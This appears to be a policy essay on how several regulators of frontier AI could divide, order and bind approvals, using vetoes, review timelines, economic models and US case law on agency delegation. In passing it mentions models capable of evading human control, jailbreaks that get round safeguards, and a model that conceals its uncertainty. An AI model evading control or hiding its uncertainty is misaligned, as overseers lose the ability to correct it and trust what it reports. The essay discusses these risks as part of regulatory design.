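# Dividing and Sequencing Approval Authority Among Several Regulators of Frontier AI

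## What it means to split and order approvals

Under approval regulation, a company may not lawfully begin or continue an activity without an approval, which is a public body's decision to allow it. The United States regulates airliners, medicines and nuclear reactors this way. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe how the same approach could apply to advanced AI. A developer would have to demonstrate safety through extensive testing and an analysis of possible threats before training a model or offering it to the public.

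With a single regulator, most of the argument is about how safe is safe enough. Once several public bodies have a say, the law must also settle which of them can refuse, who decides first, whether a later body must accept an earlier one's findings, and what happens if a body misses its deadline.

Suppose a developer has finished a new general-purpose model. A hospital wants to use the standard version for diagnosis, and a bank wants to use it to decide on loans. Medical regulators know about diagnosis and banking supervisors know about credit, but both customers would be using the product of one training run, and a flaw in the model would reach them both.

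### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Such capabilities include helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control. The word "could" matters because many of the safeguards the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their definition is too imprecise for a regulation.

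Legislators have often fallen back on computing power as a proxy when deciding which models to regulate. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Models of this type also perform better when they get more computing time to answer a question, which a count of training operations doesn't capture. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate developers, for example those whose yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount.

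A third option is to test what the model can do. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and has the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

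The choice of definition also affects the division of authority. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that two states with similar compute thresholds could count compute differently, so that one state's law covers a model the other's does not. Two federal regulators could produce the same mismatch.

### Where the law could require approval

The earliest point for requiring approval is the data centre. Mark and Scher cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires a permit to construct a reactor and a licence to operate it. A government could treat large AI computing sites similarly. The American data-centre bills covered in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mainly address energy costs, emissions and water, so a permit granted on those grounds would not be evidence that a model is safe.

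The training run comes next. This is the long and expensive computation that produces the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches rules that tighten gradually. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need permission, as they would for a rocket launch. A frontier run takes a lot of planning, which leaves time for a check. But before the run the regulator has only a plan to judge, and Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.

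Developers often use a finished model internally before they sell it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, counts this internal use among the least governed parts of the field, although it often involves the most capable versions. Rules on products mostly take effect at external release. The EU's AI Act places some duties on developers earlier, but in Mehta's reading purely internal tools stay largely outside any formal regime. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed to close part of this gap. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline includes mandatory risk assessments before training or internal deployment and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors.

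A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send it queries through an application programming interface (API), or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Mark and Scher treat these as separate gates. The difference matters in practice because a developer can switch off an API when a regulator orders it to, but nobody can recall weights from everyone who has downloaded them.

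The remaining case is use in a regulated sector, such as the hospital's diagnoses, where a model that is safe to release can still be bad at reading scans. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) separates who may release a dangerous capability from who may authorise a concrete action by a business that uses it. On that view, the developer's duties before release are valuable but not a complete substitute for authority over the use.

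A regime that requires separate approvals at successive points is called staged licensing. Approval can also apply to the company itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's framework, under which AI companies would need a public charter, with reapproval every ten years. They would still need federal approval before releasing high-risk systems.

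### Vetoes, advice and the power to stop

Several other powers resemble approval but work differently. Under a consent requirement, one body makes the decision but needs the agreement of a second, which therefore holds a veto. Under a consultation duty, the deciding body must hear the second body's advice but may decide against it. For example, Executive Order 14409 has the NSA Director designate covered models "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. These officials can object to a designation, but none of them could block it unless the order required their concurrence.

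A precondition bars one body from acting, or from approving, until another has approved. Suppose the medical-device regulator may not clear a hospital's use of an AI model until a central AI authority has cleared the model itself. The two bodies answer different questions, and neither has to endorse the other's reasoning. But if the central authority has no deadline, it can keep the model out of the hospital by never deciding, which is close to a veto it doesn't have to justify.

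Private bodies can do some of the regulatory work. Mehta summarises a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which private regulators compete to oversee developers, and the government licenses these regulators, sets the outcomes they must secure and audits them. An independent verification organisation is a private body of this kind, licensed by the government to assess a developer's safety measures. Its certificate is an approval requirement only if the law forbids the activity without one. Otherwise it is evidence that a public body can weigh as it likes. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government review.

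Unlike an approval requirement, a power to stop leaves an activity lawful until a public body intervenes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. If the regulator is slow or unsure, the model stays on the market under a power to stop but off it under an approval requirement.

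The law can also give one body the sole power to restrict a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) outlines a private draft under which only the Department of Commerce could act to halt a model, by asking a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend it. This is an exclusive-authority clause, which makes one body or procedure the only lawful means of restricting a model on stated grounds. Whether such a clause would also prevent a banking supervisor from telling one bank to stop using the model depends on its wording.

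### Three kinds of body

A sectoral regulator regulates one field. The example has two, one for medical devices and one for banks. Each understands its own field and the damage a bad decision does there, but neither has much reason to keep staff who can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

That task suits a central AI authority, which is responsible for AI models themselves, whatever sector uses them. The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Department of Commerce that evaluates models, but Mehta notes that it has no mandate to compel incident reports or to enforce anything.

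An economy-wide authority, such as a central bank or a systemic-risk committee, is responsible for effects across the whole economy or financial system. The case for giving it a role comes from banking. Mehta argues that regulation before 2008 did too little about risks that build up across many institutions at once, and that AI governance now has a similar gap because it examines models and release decisions one at a time. A jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) that works on one developer's system may also work on similar systems elsewhere before any single developer's review can lead to a response. Similarly, if forty banks use the same model and it misjudges the same group of borrowers, credit to that group may dry up, even though each bank's supervisor found the individual error tolerable.

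A general-purpose model falls under all three kinds because developers sell it through channels open to every sector. Anderljung and colleagues point out that customers can then build it into a wide range of products, possibly including safety-critical ones. The three kinds are roles, so one agency can hold two of them.

Some would prefer fewer regulators. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a panel that a more unified federal structure could help with risks that involve AI, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A merger would remove some disputes over jurisdiction, but someone inside the merged agency would still have to decide whether the lending specialists can overrule the people who tested the model. Mergers also face opposition from people who want to keep their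 authority. Even within Congress, some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### The four design choices

**Who holds a veto?** The rules should specify which regulators can veto a model and what each veto covers. If the medical-device regulator refuses approval, hospitals cannot use the model, but that is no reason to keep banks from using it. A refusal by the central authority could keep the model from everyone. If the device regulator could also veto release, banks could lose access to the model because of a concern about diagnosis. The number of vetoes also affects how often regulators approve bad models and reject good ones.

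In sequential review, the second body starts after the first has decided. In parallel review, the bodies examine the same case at the same time. A law can also combine the two, for example by letting all the bodies start together but barring sectoral regulators from approving before the central authority has.

**Does an earlier finding bind a later body?** The central authority might find that the model reliably resists attempts to manipulate it. If that finding binds, the banking supervisor must accept it and can focus on lending. Otherwise, the supervisor may test the point again, which takes time but may catch a mistake. Binding makes most sense where both bodies ask the same question. A finding that the model is safe to release is little evidence of whether it assesses borrowers accurately.

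A silence rule determines whether a missed deadline counts as approval, refusal or neither. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, comes close to treating it as approval. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, extendable by another 30, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations. But if the government doesn't complete the review in time, MeriTalk reports, the developer may deploy. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also lets models through when the reviewer is understaffed. If silence counts as refusal, understaffing keeps developers from deploying.

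These choices interact. If a precondition can be met through approval by silence, the sectoral regulators may begin their work relying on a clearance granted without review. If earlier approvals also bind them, they cannot make up for the missing review.

### One model, two routes

Suppose all four bodies in the example hold a veto within their own scope. The central AI authority needs 60 days, a systemic-risk committee 30, the banking supervisor 90 and the medical-device regulator 120. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. On the sequential route, the committee waits for the central authority, and the two sectoral regulators wait for the committee but not for each other.

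| Body | Sequential route | Parallel route |
|---|---|---|
| Central AI authority | day 0 to 60 | day 0 to 60 |
| Systemic-risk committee | day 60 to 90 | day 0 to 30 |
| Banking supervisor | day 90 to 180 | day 0 to 90 |
| Medical-device regulator | day 90 to 210 | day 0 to 120 |

Sequential reviews take as long as all the reviews added together, while parallel reviews take as long as the longest one. The bank waits 180 days for a final answer if the reviews are sequential and 90 if they are parallel, and the hospital waits 210 or 120. Mark and Scher already see a mismatch between bureaucratic timelines and the pace of AI, and after 210 days the developer may well have a newer model to offer.

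Parallel review is faster, but it wastes work if the central authority refuses approval. If the refusal comes on day 60, the committee has spent 30 days on the case and the sectoral regulators 60 days each. Under sequential review, none of them would have started. A conditional approval can be more awkward than a refusal. If the central authority requires further training to make the model safer, the device regulator may have spent two months testing a version that no hospital will use.

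The device regulator might also discover something the central authority needs to know, such as that the model conceals its uncertainty, which matters well beyond medicine. If this happens early in a parallel review, the central authority can still take it into account. In a sequential review, the central authority will already have closed its file, so the law would need a way to reopen it.

The systemic-risk committee fits badly into either timetable. Mehta's proposed measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do shows why. It multiplies three quantities:

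ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR, or "effective compute-at-risk", is the product of C, A and R. C is the effective computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of downstream systems and users it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the sector. Before release almost nobody uses the model, so R and the score are close to zero, however capable the model is. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of R for highly capable models and recalculates the score whenever reach changes. The measure is a proposal for developers' internal systems and has not yet been piloted, but the same logic applies to the bank. A committee that approves the model only once, before forty banks have adopted it, has reviewed it at the wrong time. It needs either a further review as adoption grows or the power to stop the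 model's use.

US federal law contained neither route in early December 2026, because no statute required approval to release a frontier model. Keith reported on December 2 that states were legislating in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, and Tam noted in *United States*, a survey from late November, that congressional proposals for mandatory evaluation before deployment had not yet become law. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders have had trouble judging that description because the White House finalised the testing framework in August but, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing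 AI models remains hidden*, did not publish it.

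## What formal models show about several approvers

A second regulator with a veto will stop some dangerous AI models that the first one missed, but also some harmless ones. Whether adding the second regulator is worthwhile depends on how often regulators err, whether they make the same mistakes, and how long the extra review takes. Economists have studied these questions with simplified mathematical models.

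### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organising people who sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a project that one person rejects can still go ahead if another approves it.

A law that gives every regulator a veto creates a hierarchy. If the law instead accepted a certificate from any one of several independent verification organisations, it would create a polyarchy, because a developer could take a rejected model to another organisation.

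Suppose 100 AI models come up for approval, of which 90 are safe and 10 are unsafe. Each reviewer passes a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. These numbers are invented. A single reviewer passes 90 × 0.9 = 81 safe models and 10 × 0.2 = 2 unsafe ones. Other arrangements give these averages:

| Rule | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved |
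|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 81 | 2 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 72.9 | 0.4 |
| Two reviewers, either is enough | 89.1 | 3.6 |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 65.6 | 0.08 |
| Three reviewers, any two are enough | 87.5 | 1.0 |

Adding a second veto to a single reviewer costs 8.1 safe releases and prevents 1.6 unsafe ones. If B is the benefit of one safe release and H the harm from one unsafe release, the second veto pays when

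1.6 × H > 8.1 × B, or H > 5.06 × B.

So the harm from an unsafe release has to be more than about five times the benefit of a safe one. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would probably meet that condition, but one that sometimes writes bad marketing copy would not.

Each further veto requires a much higher ratio of H to B to justify it. Adding a third prevents only 0.32 unsafe releases and blocks 7.3 safe ones, so H must be about 23 times B. For a fourth, H must be more than 100 times B. The required ratio is also higher when unsafe models are rarer. If only one model in 100 were unsafe, H would have to be about 56 times B to justify even the second veto.

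Below the five-to-one ratio, letting either reviewer approve beats having one reviewer, since it makes the same trade in reverse. If reviews are free, a single reviewer is therefore never strictly the best of these three options. But reviews do have a cost, and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) accounts for it. The paper also considers committees that need only some of their members to agree. In the example, if a review costs 5% of B and the second reviewer sees only the models that still need a decision, a single reviewer is best when H is between about 4.5 and 7.7 times B.

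The two-out-of-three committee is better than a single reviewer on both counts, but it can take up to three reviews. It also requires regulators to accept being outvoted, which makes sense only if all three are answering the same question.

Approvers often look for different flaws. Suppose five of the ten unsafe models have a dangerous cyber capability and five misjudge borrowers. The central AI authority catches 80% of the cyber problems but passes the models that misjudge borrowers as readily as it passes safe ones, and the banking supervisor does the opposite. The authority alone would approve 5.5 unsafe models. Adding the supervisor's veto reduces this to 1.8 but again blocks 8.1 safe releases, so the veto is worthwhile once the harm from an unsafe release (H) is about 2.2 times the benefit of a safe one (B). If the supervisor's refusal applies only to banks, even less benefit is lost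 because everyone else can go on using the model. On these numbers, the case for a veto is stronger when the bodies look for different flaws and limit their refusals to their own sector.

### Shared mistakes and reduced effort

If two reviewers run the same tests on the same data, they may reach the same verdict every time. In that case, requiring both to approve lets through 81 safe models and 2 unsafe ones, the same as requiring only one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that the number of checks alone provides little assurance, since checks that share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption can fail together.

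A second veto is less worthwhile when the reviewers' mistakes overlap only on unsafe models. Suppose the reviewers make independent mistakes about safe models, but the second repeats the first's verdict on half of the unsafe ones. Two vetoes then approve 1.2 unsafe models, so the second prevents only 0.8 unsafe releases while blocking 8.1 safe ones. The ratio of harm to benefit needed to justify it doubles to about ten. Such overlap could occur if both regulators relied on the same benchmark for dangerous capabilities but had unrelated worries about paperwork.

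*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) allows for this difference between good and bad cases. Its statistical model uses votes from 28 language models on four tasks. When errors tend to coincide, even a very large committee keeps making some of them, and the best number of approvals to require can change. Because the voters are language models, the results don't apply directly to government staff, but they are relevant to any evaluator that uses language models to grade test results.

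Using different companies' models does not necessarily solve the problem. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system in which panels of models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single model did. An error in a shared set of reference answers can also affect a whole panel. A second approval is worth more if the second body has its own tests and data.

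Reviewers may also put in less effort if they know someone else will check. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work on duplicate agencies for taking the agencies' behaviour as given. In his model, a politician decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies, which may disagree with the politician's aims, choose their own policies or effort. A collective action problem can then arise, with each agency leaving the work to the others.

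A little slacking can cancel the benefit of a second veto. If each reviewer in the example becomes careless enough to pass unsafe models with probability 0.45 instead of 0.2, two required approvals let through 10 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 2, unsafe models. One careful reviewer lets through about as many and rejects eight fewer safe models.

A veto can also change what work the first agency does. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007) models an overseer that can only veto new regulations and sees only part of the effort behind them. Such oversight can improve the regulations, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest. Similarly, a central AI authority that needs a second body's consent might produce many benchmark scores and cut back on open-ended probing, which is harder to document.

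### The cost of waiting

The gap between sequential and parallel review can widen after a refusal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the central AI authority needs 60 days and the banking supervisor 90. If either refuses, the developer spends 30 days repairing the model, and both bodies then review and approve the new version. Under parallel review, the supervisor stops work as soon as the authority refuses.

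| What happens | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve the first version | 150 days | 90 days |
| The central authority refuses the first version | 240 days | 180 days |
| The banking supervisor refuses the first version | 330 days | 210 days |

A late refusal by the supervisor causes the longest delay because the sequential route starts again from the beginning. If the authority's original approval still covered the repaired model, that route would take 270 days instead of 330. The parallel route would still take 210 days, since the supervisor's review is the longer of the two.

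Sequential review saves only a modest amount of staff time here. With the error rates above, the central authority refuses 17 models in 100, so parallel review wastes on average about ten days of the supervisor's time per application. Getting a decision at least 60 days earlier seems well worth that time. Parallel review would look less attractive if the authority refused most applications, or if the supervisor had so few specialists that work on applications the authority will refuse delayed the others.

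Delay also affects whether a second veto is worthwhile. Suppose a model is useful for two years before a successor replaces it, and each day of delay shortens that period by a day. If the supervisor starts after the authority, its review adds 90 days, and H must be nearly 11 times B for the second veto to be worthwhile. If they review in parallel, the supervisor adds only 30 days, and a ratio of about seven is enough. Both figures assume that refused models are never released. If developers can repair the safe models that regulators refuse and release them on the timetable above, a mistaken refusal removes months of use rather than all of it. The ratios then fall to roughly eight and three, provided that the reviews still keep the unsafe models out.

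### When each gatekeeper adds a burden

Approval can become too costly even if no regulator refuses it. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) illustrates this with a car park beside a village, where drivers need both a green permit and a red permit, each sold by a different person. If the green seller raises the price, fewer people park and the red seller loses customers, but the green seller has no reason to care about that loss.

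Let *a* be the most that any driver would pay, and suppose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. A single owner would charge a/2. Two independent sellers each charge a/3, so the driver pays 2a/3. With n sellers, the number of cars is

Q = Q₀ / (n + 1),

where Q₀ is the number that would park if it were free. If Q₀ is 100, one seller leaves 50 cars in the car park, two leave 33 and four leave 20. The sellers lose out as well, since four of them together earn 36% less than a single owner would. Economists call this an anticommons: several people can each exclude others from a resource, so too few people use it.

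For regulators, the "price" would be the tests, documents and conditions that each one demands. *Majoritarian Management of the Commons and Anti-Commons*, a conference paper, says the model "seems directly applicable" to developers who need permits from several agencies. Buchanan and Yoon are more careful, pointing out that officials may have no interest in maximising revenue and may need a legal reason to refuse a permit, so the model captures only part of their behaviour. They also accept that environmental authorities have prevented some harmful development as well as some worthwhile development.

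The fit is also loose because the permit sellers keep the money that drivers pay, whereas an extra month of testing demanded by a regulator is a pure loss unless the test finds something. Since the formula leaves out any harm that exclusion might prevent, it can't be used to determine how many regulators a dangerous technology should have. It does show that nobody is responsible for the total burden, a problem that deadlines for individual agencies would not solve. A shared application, or one body with the power to strike out duplicate requests, would address it.

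### Separate regulators as a guard against capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that splitting regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several self-interested regulators can reduce this danger. A regulator might, for example, secretly agree with a firm to hide bad news in return for a favour. To prevent this, the government has to make honesty at least as attractive as the bargain. Laffont and Martimort find that competition between regulators makes this easier.

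Laffont and Martimort claim robustness for their result only when the regulators make "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its private characteristics. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort 1999), one regulator moves before the other. Splitting authority between them lowers both efficiency and the profit that the firm makes from its private information, but it benefits governments that have trouble committing themselves to a policy.

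The protection comes from dividing the work and the monitoring, rather than from giving two bodies a veto over the same file. If the central AI authority and the banking supervisor both rely on the developer's own safety report, the developer needs to mislead them only once. If each has its own access to the model, hiding a problem is harder. This fits with the remedy for the anticommons, because regulators can share an application form and still collect their own evidence.

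### Admitting a technology sector by sector

A government can also let a new technology into some sectors before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In simplified form, a sector should switch when

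yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will prove disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive in that case, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and L is the discounted loss if it cannot. Sectors where L is small should adopt the technology first, and the others should wait until μ has fallen.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After ten years without a disaster, μ falls to about 13%, and after twenty to about 8%. If a disaster happens, half the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the optimal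 pace of adoption reaches every sector in about 40 years, compared with almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage in a disaster, and because when growth is fast, a short delay loses little compared with the value of the distant future. The paper warns that its conclusions depend on its assumptions, and 40 years is no guide to approving a particular AI model that will be obsolete much sooner.

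The order in which sectors adopt the technology is more useful for dividing authority. Companies consider only their own losses, so they adopt too quickly and sometimes in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on the technology would slow adoption but could not make the platforms adopt last. Separate taxes for each sector could, but regulators would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each. A cruder alternative is to let low-damage sectors adopt freely and bar the rest until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this rule is better than no regulation when companies ignore part of the harm.

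The formula suggests a division of labour. Sectoral regulators are well placed to estimate L and η. A health regulator, for example, can judge what a bad diagnosis does to patients and whether a hospital could return to its old system. But μ is common to every sector, so it makes little sense for each regulator to estimate it alone. A central AI authority or an economy-wide authority could estimate μ and tell the sectoral regulators when it changes.

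### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows that the assumption matters a great deal. His own model has two periods, and harm becomes visible only through use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

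Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring discounting, that full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 3. The expected result for one period is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so without any learning the government should refuse. If use is reversible, however, it should allow full use straight away. It expects to lose 0.05 in the first period, but then it knows whether the technology is harmful. With probability 0.65 the technology is harmless and brings another benefit of 1, and otherwise the government stops it. The expected total is −0.05 + 0.65 = 0.60.

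If use is irreversible, allowing full use is worth −0.10, because the government can do nothing about the damage it discovers. The best choice is to allow about 46% of full use in the first period and expand if nothing goes wrong, which is worth about 0.10. Gans's general finding is similar. When learning requires use, learning speeds up reversible adoption. If adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can make a moderately pessimistic one willing to experiment.

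The same numbers show when laboratory testing is worth waiting for. Suppose the government allows no use in the first period and relies on a test that never flags a harmless technology but misses some harmful ones. If use is reversible, waiting is better than immediate use only if the test catches more than about 93% of harmful technologies, but if use is irreversible, a test that catches 22% is good enough. So even a mediocre test could justify holding back model weights, which nobody can recall once they are published, while API access goes ahead. The calculation assumes that withdrawal also stops the damage, which is false if someone has already used the API to build a weapon.

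Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble market conditions, as with medicines and building codes. They work less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless at first and change behaviour only after wide use. A central AI authority can look for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, but a systemic-risk committee has to watch how banks behave once they use the model. This is another reason to let the committee review the model again as adoption grows. In a later paper, Gans finds that liability and other remedies after the event outperform prior restrictions in many scenarios.

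Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. They assume that a company cannot undo an increase in scale, and that it may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. A cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best guaranteed result. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This favours gradual approval over a single yes or no. However, the guarantee covers only uncertainty about what the company knows and wants, not the risk that the regulator misreads its own evidence.

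### The missing error rates

None of these models can show how often real evaluators are wrong about frontier AI. Records from other regulated fields can replace the invented day counts but not the 0.9 and 0.2, and no official evaluator of frontier models appears to have published its error rates.

Such rates are hard to measure. If a regulator refuses a safe model, nobody can observe that it would have been safe in use. If it approves an unsafe one, the flaw may go undiscovered for years or forever. Evaluators could get a partial answer by testing models with deliberately planted dangerous flaws. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends another method for automated judges in medicine, in which auditors who don't know the original verdict review a random sample of cases, including those that nobody flagged and those on which the judges agreed.

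The value of a second veto depends heavily on the share of unsafe models that reviewers pass. If they pass 5% instead of 20%, and nothing else in the original example changes, H must be about 17 times B before a second veto is worth adding. If they pass 40%, a ratio of 3.4 is enough, provided that the second reviewer doesn't miss the same models as the first.

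## When the law lets one body's approval bind another

In the hospital example, the medical-device regulator must wait for the central AI authority. Congress, the device regulator itself or a presidential order could impose that precondition. American courts have often decided whether one agency may let another body's decision settle its own, and European courts have faced similar disputes. None of the cases below concerns AI.

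### Conditions and handovers

Subdelegation means an agency passes on a power Congress gave it. The leading American case is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, recalls that as a young clerk he found the earlier law "a confusing mess", and credits the ruling with putting it in order.

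The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) make established telephone companies share parts of their networks with new competitors. Before doing so, the FCC had to consider whether a competitor would be "impaired" without a given part. The FCC provisionally found impairment nationwide for the switches that serve homes and small businesses, and left state commissions to make exceptions for local markets. The states had almost unlimited freedom to define those markets. If a state didn't finish its analysis within nine months, the FCC would do it instead. A company that disliked a state's decision could complain to the FCC, but the FCC did not promise to answer.

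The court struck the scheme down. An agency may normally delegate decisions to its own subordinates, but it needs affirmative evidence that Congress permits it to delegate them to an outside body. The court reasoned that when outsiders decide, voters cannot easily tell whom to hold responsible, and the outsiders may pursue their own aims. The court applied this rule even though the state commissions were public bodies with power to regulate telephones.

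The D.C. Circuit accepted three kinds of outside help. An agency can have someone else gather facts. It can ask for advice, provided that it doesn't rubber-stamp the advice. And if it has broad discretion to permit or forbid an activity, it can make its approval conditional on another body's decision, as long as that decision has a "reasonable connection" to its own. For example, an earlier court had allowed the superintendent of a national seashore on Fire Island, New York, to require drivers to get a permit from a neighbouring town before they applied for a federal one. The town's permit was an obviously relevant local concern. The FCC, by contrast, had given the states almost all of a decision that Congress had told the FCC to make.

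### A labour-market test before a visa

Labour certification shows how hard it can be to tell a condition from a handover. The H-2B visa lets American employers bring in foreign workers for temporary jobs outside agriculture. Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to decide on employers' petitions "after consultation with appropriate agencies". Before deciding, Homeland Security consults the Department of Labor, which certifies that no American workers are available for the job and that hiring foreigners will not harm the pay and conditions of Americans in similar work.

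For decades, an employer refused a certificate by the Department of Labor could take its evidence to the immigration authorities, who considered the case afresh and sometimes approved it. Rules issued in December 2008 ended this. Homeland Security now won't consider a petition without a certificate from the Department of Labor, and the 2008 rules let a refused employer appeal only to a board inside that department, which considered no new evidence.

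Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether this was lawful. The Third Circuit upheld it in *Louisiana Forestry Association v. Secretary, U.S. Department of Labor* (2014). The employers were challenging a wage rule that the Department of Labor estimated would raise average hourly pay by $4.83 and cost employers about $847 million a year. They argued that Homeland Security had unlawfully given away its power. The court replied that Homeland Security had only set a condition and still had to decide other things, such as whether the worker intended to go home afterwards. It also reasoned that Congress had not defined "consultation", and that the Department of Labor's expertise and long experience with certificates supplied the reasonable connection.

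The Tenth Circuit's *G.H. Daniels III & Associates, Inc. v. Perez* (2015) reached the opposite result. The court pointed out that the Third Circuit's argument works only when the Department of Labor approves, because a denial leaves Homeland Security nothing to decide. It accepted that the Department of Labor could give advice in the form of a certificate, but Homeland Security had to be free to reject that advice, and it had given up that freedom whenever the Department of Labor refused a certificate.

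The Tenth Circuit is right that a veto is a decision, but every precondition gives the first body a veto, including the Fire Island town permit, so that cannot be the whole test. A better way to reconcile the cases is to ask what Congress told the second agency to decide. The seashore superintendent had general discretion over driving and could treat the town's view as one ground for refusal. Homeland Security had to answer a specific statutory question about American workers, and Congress told it to consult others first.

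Neither ruling settles the matter. The Tenth Circuit's decision is unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent. The court also declined to rule on a law that might have authorised Homeland Security to delegate the decision, because the government had cited it too late. The Third Circuit called its decision difficult and said it felt bound to defer to Homeland Security's reading of the statute. Under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

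The Supreme Court abolished that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). An agency that claims "consultation" includes a veto must now persuade a judge that this is the best reading. The change probably helps the Tenth Circuit's position, although the trial judge in the Third Circuit case wrote that the rule would have survived even with less deference.

Courts in later H-2B cases mostly avoided the question. In December 2020 the Fourth Circuit upheld newer rules that the two departments had issued together, finding that an agency with a duty to advise has an implied power to make rules about how it does so. It did not decide whether a refusal could be final, because the employers had sued eight years after the 2008 rule, past the six-year limit. The employers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, which the government opposed in the Department of Justice's *Brief for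 the Respondents in Opposition* (2021). The Supreme Court does not appear to have resolved the point since.

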